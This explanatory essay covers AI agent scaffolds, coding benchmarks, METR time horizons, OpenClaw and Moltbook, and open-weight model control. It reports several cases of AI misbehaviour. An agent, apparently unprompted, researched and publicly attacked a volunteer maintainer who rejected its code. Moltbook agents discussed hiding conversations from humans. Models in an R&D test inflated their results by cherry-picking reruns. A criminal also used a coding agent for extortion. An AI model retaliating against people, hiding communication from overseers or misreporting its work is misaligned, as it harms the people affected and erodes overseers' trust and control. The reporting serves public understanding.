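Richards's scaffold added almost nothing to GPT-4's score on the GAIA questions, but scaffolds have had a larger effect on programming tests. In 2024, researchers at Princeton University gave GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, 300 real problems from open-source projects. For each one, the model had to change the project's code so that it passed hidden tests.

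| What surrounded GPT-4 Turbo | Problems solved |
| --- | --- |
| A search for relevant files, then one attempt | 2.7% |
| A loop with an ordinary command line | 11% |
| SWE-agent, a loop with commands designed for the model | 18% |

SWE-agent showed the model about a hundred lines of a file at a time and rejected edits that contained syntax errors. The model immediately got an error message for mistakes that might otherwise have gone unnoticed for several steps. Most of the improvement came from running the model in a loop at all, which quadrupled the score. Careful design then raised the score by about another two-thirds.

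So a good builder could make a big difference to a weak model, although at 18% it still failed more than four problems in five. The Princeton group also published its code, so anyone could use it for free to get the same gain.

The advantage of an elaborate scaffold then shrank. In 2025 the SWE-agent developers released mini-SWE-agent, a loop that reads a command from the model's reply, runs it and returns the output. With Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, it solved 65% of a standard set of problems, when most of the more elaborate agents solved about 70%. By then AI companies were training their models specifically to work as agents. The models had learned much of what AutoGPT's long prompt was meant to make them do, such as keeping to a format and choosing a sensible tool.

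Mini-SWE-agent's developers advertised 100 lines of code, but Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, counted about 9,000. The 100 lines cover only the part that runs the loop, and another hundred or so handle the computer the agent works on. The 9,000 figure presumably includes the rest of the package.

### Different models in the same scaffold

The standard problem set in that test was SWE-bench Verified, 500 problems that human reviewers had checked to make sure they were solvable. SWE-bench compares the models themselves by running each one in mini-SWE-agent, which gives them no tools beyond a command line. This setup is a simple version of ReAct, the 2022 technique that AutoGPT's loop resembled.

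| Model in mini-SWE-agent | Date of result | Problems solved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 2025 | about 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2025 | 65% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | September 2026 | 96.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | September 2026 | 96.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | September 2026 | 97.0% |

GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, was already newer than the model most AutoGPT users had. Changing the model raised the score by about 75 points, while a more elaborate scaffold raised Claude Sonnet 4's score by about five. The 2026 results come from Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). Vals AI has since stopped running the test on new models because the scores are so close to the maximum.

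Some of the rise may not reflect skill. The problems come from public projects, so newer models may have seen the solutions during training. Differences in the loop or its step limit could also account for a few points. But neither seems likely to explain most of a jump from 22% to 97%. AutoGPT had also done far better in the household games when researchers replaced GPT-3.5 with GPT-4.

### Measuring progress in human time

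Scores on a fixed test stop being informative once models solve nearly everything in it. METR, which tested simple GPT-4 agents in 2023, developed a measure that can keep rising, called the time horizon. It is the length of task that an AI agent can complete at a given success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled person would take.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks in software and AI research. In the shortest, which take a person a few seconds, the agent has to do something like pick the shell script out of four file names. One of the eight-hour tasks is to make a program for testing financial trades run 30 times faster. The researchers timed skilled people on most of the tasks and had each agent attempt each task about eight times. They then fitted a curve to each agent's results:

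P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here *t* is the time a person takes, *h* is the agent's time horizon, and β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the agent has a 50% chance of success.

OpenAI's o3, released in 2025, had a 50% time horizon of about 110 minutes. If β is 0.86, o3 would have an 80% chance of completing a task that takes a person 22 minutes and a 20% chance of completing one that takes just over nine hours. That value of β is an assumption, but it fits the finding by Kwa and colleagues that models' 80% time horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% ones. The horizon measures how long a task takes a person, not how long the agent works. The agent might finish a two-hour task in ten minutes, or fail a five-minute one.

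| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 9 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 36 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 5 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 110 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 to 14.5 hours |

METR's February estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 14.5 hours, but the September edition of Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives about 12 hours, probably because METR had adjusted its calculation in between.

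These numbers make the failures of 2023 less surprising. Building a website or running a business takes a person much longer than five minutes, and many AutoGPT runs used GPT-3.5. The GPT-3.5 tested was an early version, and AutoGPT may have used a somewhat better one, but GPT-3.5 was still the weaker of OpenAI's two main models.

Kwa and colleagues found that time horizons had doubled about every 207 days since 2019. At that rate, GPT-4's five-minute horizon would have grown to about three hours by February 2026. The actual figure was at least four times higher, so progress must have sped up. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the original chart's doubling time as four months, but it was about seven. A doubling time closer to four months fits the more recent models.

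The agents also began to fail in different ways. Kwa and colleagues reviewed 31 failed runs by a late-2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, a model OpenAI released in 2024. GPT-4 repeated an unsuccessful action in 12 of its runs, while o1 did so in only two. This was the looping that AutoGPT's users complained about, and most of it disappeared with a better model. But o1 gave up too early in 16 runs, twice as many as GPT-4. The comparison isn't quite even, since o1 was failing at harder tasks.

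Each time horizon measures a model and a scaffold together, so better scaffolds could have produced some of the growth. But in early 2026, METR tested the coding scaffolds that Anthropic and OpenAI sell with their own models and found no clear advantage over its own simpler ones. Most of the increase therefore probably came from the models.

### How far to trust the time horizons

Statisticians have found weaknesses in these estimates, though none that would reverse the trend. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 AIs without assuming that each tenfold increase in human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Tasks that take people two minutes turned out to be nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes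 to five hours. GPT-4's successors passed through this easier range, so the early part of the rise after 2023 looks more impressive than it was.

For long tasks, the problem is that most of the human times are estimates. The revised set that METR introduced in January 2026 had 228 tasks, 31 of which take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. METR (2026) later calculated that errors in the human times might have inflated the best models' 50% horizons enough to justify cutting them by about 30%, but it couldn't rule out any cut from zero to 60%.

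*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) found an error in the opposite direction. METR had averaged only the times of people who succeeded, and accounting for those who failed raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, which suggests that the speed of progress is much better established than any one model's horizon.

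Even a correct horizon can mislead people about what they can delegate. In METR's February figures, Claude Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was one hour and three minutes, about a fourteenth of its 50% horizon. Someone who needs the agent to succeed four times out of five could trust it with an hour's work, but would have to check longer work carefully.

### A loop in one line

Geoffrey Huntley, an Australian software developer, showed in July 2025 how little scaffold an individual now had to write. His technique, which he named "Ralph" after a dim but persistent boy in *The Simpsons*, is essentially one line:

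```
while :; do cat PROMPT.md | claude ; done
```

Ralph's line of code passes a file of instructions to a coding agent, waits for the agent to finish, and starts it again with the same file, indefinitely. The agent begins each round with an empty context window and reads the project's files, including a to-do list that it updates, to see what has already been done. AutoGPT, by contrast, had tried to carry its history forward in the prompt and lost track when the history grew too long.

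The one line depends on a lot of other people's software. The coding agent it starts is a commercial product with its own loop and tools, and the model inside it cost a company far more to develop. Huntley used the technique to build CURSED, a programming language whose keywords are Gen Z slang. This took about three months, and he rewrote his instructions whenever the agent went wrong. He rejected the idea that the technique made engineers unnecessary.

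Building a new programming language also suits a loop like this unusually well, because the agent can run programs in the language and get error messages when they fail. It would get no such feedback from writing a business plan. Huntley's result shows what an experienced developer could do with almost no scaffold, but a beginner might not do as well.

Jarred Sumner's "Rewriting Bun in Rust", from July 2026, describes a much larger job. Sumner created Bun, a program that runs JavaScript programs, and he moved about 535,000 lines of its code from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. One engineer supervised Claude throughout. Someone working eight hours a day would have had to read about a hundred lines a minute to keep up. No one can review code carefully at that speed, so most of the checking must have been automatic.

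Besides a better model, Sumner had two advantages that AutoGPT's users lacked. The old version of Bun already showed what the new one should do, and he knew it better than almost anyone. He was also not a hobbyist, since Anthropic had bought Bun in December 2025. The rewrite is strong evidence that one expert can now direct work that would once have occupied a team, but it is weaker evidence of what amateurs can do.

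### OpenClaw and the agents' forum

OpenClaw came closest to repeating AutoGPT's success with the public. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer who had founded a successful software company, released it in November 2025. He called it Clawdbot until January 2026, when Anthropic objected that the name was too close to Claude. He renamed it Moltbot, then OpenClaw three days later. He joined OpenAI in February.

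OpenClaw runs on the user's own computer and takes requests through messaging services such as WhatsApp. The user chooses a model, which can then read files, browse the web and type commands into the operating system. The scaffold also wakes the agent at regular intervals to check for tasks. AutoGPT had most of these features in some form, apart from the messaging and the scheduled waking. The models had changed more than the basic design, and users now trusted them with their email and calendars, though OpenClaw's popularity doesn't prove that the agents did this work well.

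In late January 2026 Matt Schlicht, an American entrepreneur, opened Moltbook, a discussion site where only AI agents were supposed to post. Within days, people were sharing screenshots of agents founding a religion and discussing how to hide their conversations from humans. But the site had no reliable way to keep people out. Researchers at Wiz, a security company, found an unsecured database that would have let anyone post as any agent. They also found that about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each.

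In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Ning Li tried to estimate how many agents people were steering. An OpenClaw agent left alone tends to post at regular intervals because its scaffold wakes it on a schedule. A person who keeps giving it instructions disrupts that pattern. By this test, about 15% of the active agents were acting alone, about 55% showed signs of human influence, and the rest fell in between. None of the six viral episodes that Li traced began with a clearly autonomous agent.

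Timing is indirect evidence of an agent's independence. An agent could post on schedule after its owner had told it to start a religion, and a technical fault could make an independent agent look irregular. The first error seems more likely to matter, so 15% may overestimate the share of agents whose ideas did not come from their owners. As with ChaosGPT, many readers credited the software with things its users had probably asked for.

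### An attack on a volunteer

In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent calling itself MJ Rathbun submitted a small speed improvement to Matplotlib, a free program for drawing graphs. Scott Shambaugh, one of the volunteers who maintain Matplotlib, turned it down because the project had set that task aside for human newcomers. Apparently without being asked to by its operator, the agent then looked into Shambaugh's past work and published a post on its own blog accusing him of prejudice against AI and of protecting his own position. It later posted an apology.

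The operator came forward anonymously about a week later. They said they had set the agent up to find and fix bugs in scientific software, given it its own accounts and a blog, and then mostly left it alone. They denied asking for the attack or reading it before it appeared. However, the agent's personality file contained instructions to have strong opinions and not to back down.

The operator's account is plausible, though it comes from an anonymous person with a reason to avoid blame. If it's true, the builder supplied a combative character and the means to publish, while the model chose the target and wrote the accusations. MJ Rathbun's operator produced a noticeable character with a short text file, whereas Ayrey had needed months of work and a fine-tuned model to create Truth Terminal's. MJ Rathbun was also far more competent than ChaosGPT, which had never singled out a real person,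 let alone researched one.

### A criminal with a coding agent

Anthropic described a more serious case in August 2025. A criminal had used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including health and emergency services, and to demand money for not publishing it. The agent helped with nearly every stage, from breaking into networks to deciding how much to ask for. Anthropic thought one person had done what would previously have taken a team.

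Anthropic had an interest in showing that it catches criminals, but it also had to admit that its product had helped one, which makes its account more credible. It is unclear how skilled the criminal already was, so nobody can say how much of the damage a complete beginner could have done. Claude Code was a standard product, and as with Ralph, a company supplied the hardest parts of the scaffold and the entire model.

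### What the models still leave to people

The newest models are still worse at deciding what is worth doing than at doing it. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on tasks that staff at Epoch AI, a research group, do regularly, including graphic design and planning research projects. The researchers graded the results by hand against the standard they expect of a colleague. In October the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

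In a later round, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. None of them met the employee standard on any task. They tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they preferred their own work to better work by people. This preference matters for agents like Truth Terminal because Ayrey contributed a great deal by recognising the best of many possible posts, and a model that overrates its own output would do that poorly.

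Research is even harder. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked two models to invent a new training technique and gave each 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. They compared the results with a method that human researchers had published too recently for the models to have seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, adjusted for slower training, apparently by copying older methods. Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

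Both models made their results look better than they were by repeating nearly identical training runs and presenting the ones that happened to score well. Fable 5 described its own reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Because the experiments were real, an expert needs much longer to detect this than to detect the test readers AutoGPT made up for Piltch's tutorial in 2023.

METR's staff reached a similar conclusion about judgment. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added longer and more open-ended tasks to METR's tests. One task was to design a new evaluation for AI models, and Newsroom America reported that METR's employees didn't consider any of the models' designs useful. Models have improved faster at coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers, which makes these skills easy to train.

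Work inside companies may also be messier than METR's tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons that OpenAI and Google measured on their own work with horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolations were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. Naam used projections rather than METR's direct measurements, and the two companies' tasks may be unusually hard. Still, a gap that large is a good reason not to assume that an agent with a 12-hour horizon can replace someone for a day and a half.

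### Running a model is not making one

None of the builders from 2023 and 2024 trained a language model from scratch. Ayrey came closest, using 500 megabytes of text, which would be about 125 million tokens at four characters per token. Meta trained Llama 3, the most likely base for Truth Terminal, on more than 15 trillion tokens, about 120,000 times as many.

Training the 70-billion-parameter version also took Meta about 6.4 million hours of computing on specialised chips, or around 730 years on a single chip. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that would cost nearly $13 million, excluding staff and earlier experiments. Ayrey did contribute something, since Llama would not have become obsessed with goatse on its own, but he was redirecting abilities that Meta had paid for.

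The agents of 2025 and 2026 depend on large developers in the same way. Huntley needed only one line of code because companies had trained models to do the rest. If those companies had stopped improving their models in March 2023, better scaffolds would have raised GPT-4's scores somewhat, as SWE-agent did, but probably not anywhere near 2026 levels. The companies would have written their own scaffolds if hobbyists had stopped, and eventually they did, but they could not have supplied ChaosGPT's goals or Truth Terminal's sense of humour.

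### Who can switch an agent off?

A company that provides a model through an API sees every request and can refuse to answer, as OpenAI could have done with ChaosGPT. Anthropic closed the accounts of the criminal who used Claude Code, but only after the attacks on at least 17 organisations.

Users can also make themselves harder to notice. MJ Rathbun's operator switched among models from several providers, so no single company could see everything the agent did. Each company could still have refused any request that looked dangerous, but an attack on a volunteer's reputation consists mostly of harmless steps, such as reading a web page and writing a blog post.

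Once a company publishes a model's weights, it loses even this much control. Meta could not have switched off Truth Terminal's model or taken back the copies of Llama on other people's computers, and could only have declined to release the next version.

Downloadable, or open-weight, models used to be much weaker than the best commercial ones, as Vicuna's score of zero in the simulated shop showed. The gap is now a few months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured it by finding the first day on which a publicly available closed model had matched an open-weight model's score on a combined benchmark. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177.

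The gap widens by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. The widening between releases partly explains why other estimates are slightly higher. Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months, and Mozilla calculates about 4.4 months from METR's data. None of these estimates includes models that companies have built but not released.

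A lag in months can be converted into a difference in time horizons:

closed horizon / open horizon = 2^(lag / doubling time)

If open models lag closed ones by 4.4 months, as Mozilla estimates, and the task length closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, the best closed model can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open one can. When the best closed model succeeds at 12-hour tasks half the time, the best open model does so at tasks of almost seven hours. Both lengths are far beyond what any model available to builders in 2023 could manage.

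A model that anyone is free to download can still be hard to run. Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters, so at one byte each, the weights alone need 1.1 terabytes of memory, many times what a home computer has. Most individuals would have to rent servers, and the company that owns the servers could cut off their access if it knew what they were doing, but they could take the same weights to another company. Smaller open models run on cheaper machines but are less capable.

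Pirate Wires's claim that "locking down AI is a fantasy" is therefore right about models that are already public. No law could have retrieved Llama after Ayrey and thousands of others had downloaded it. The claim is much weaker for models that don't exist yet. Training a leading model takes so much money and computing power that only a few organisations can do it, and each of them decides whether to publish the weights. Governments can pressure those few organisations much more easily than everyone who can download and run a model.

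This control is temporary, since a dangerous ability that first appears in a closed model may appear in a downloadable one three to six months later. The delay still helps if people use it, for instance to fix software before attackers get a model that can find its flaws. But open models can be dangerous without matching the best closed ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 test in which an open model turned published security fixes for a web browser into working attacks before users had received the update.

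American politicians considered banning open-weight models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla. A ban on American releases could have stopped Amazon from publishing Ergo, but it would not have applied to the Chinese company behind Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model about three months ahead of Ergo.
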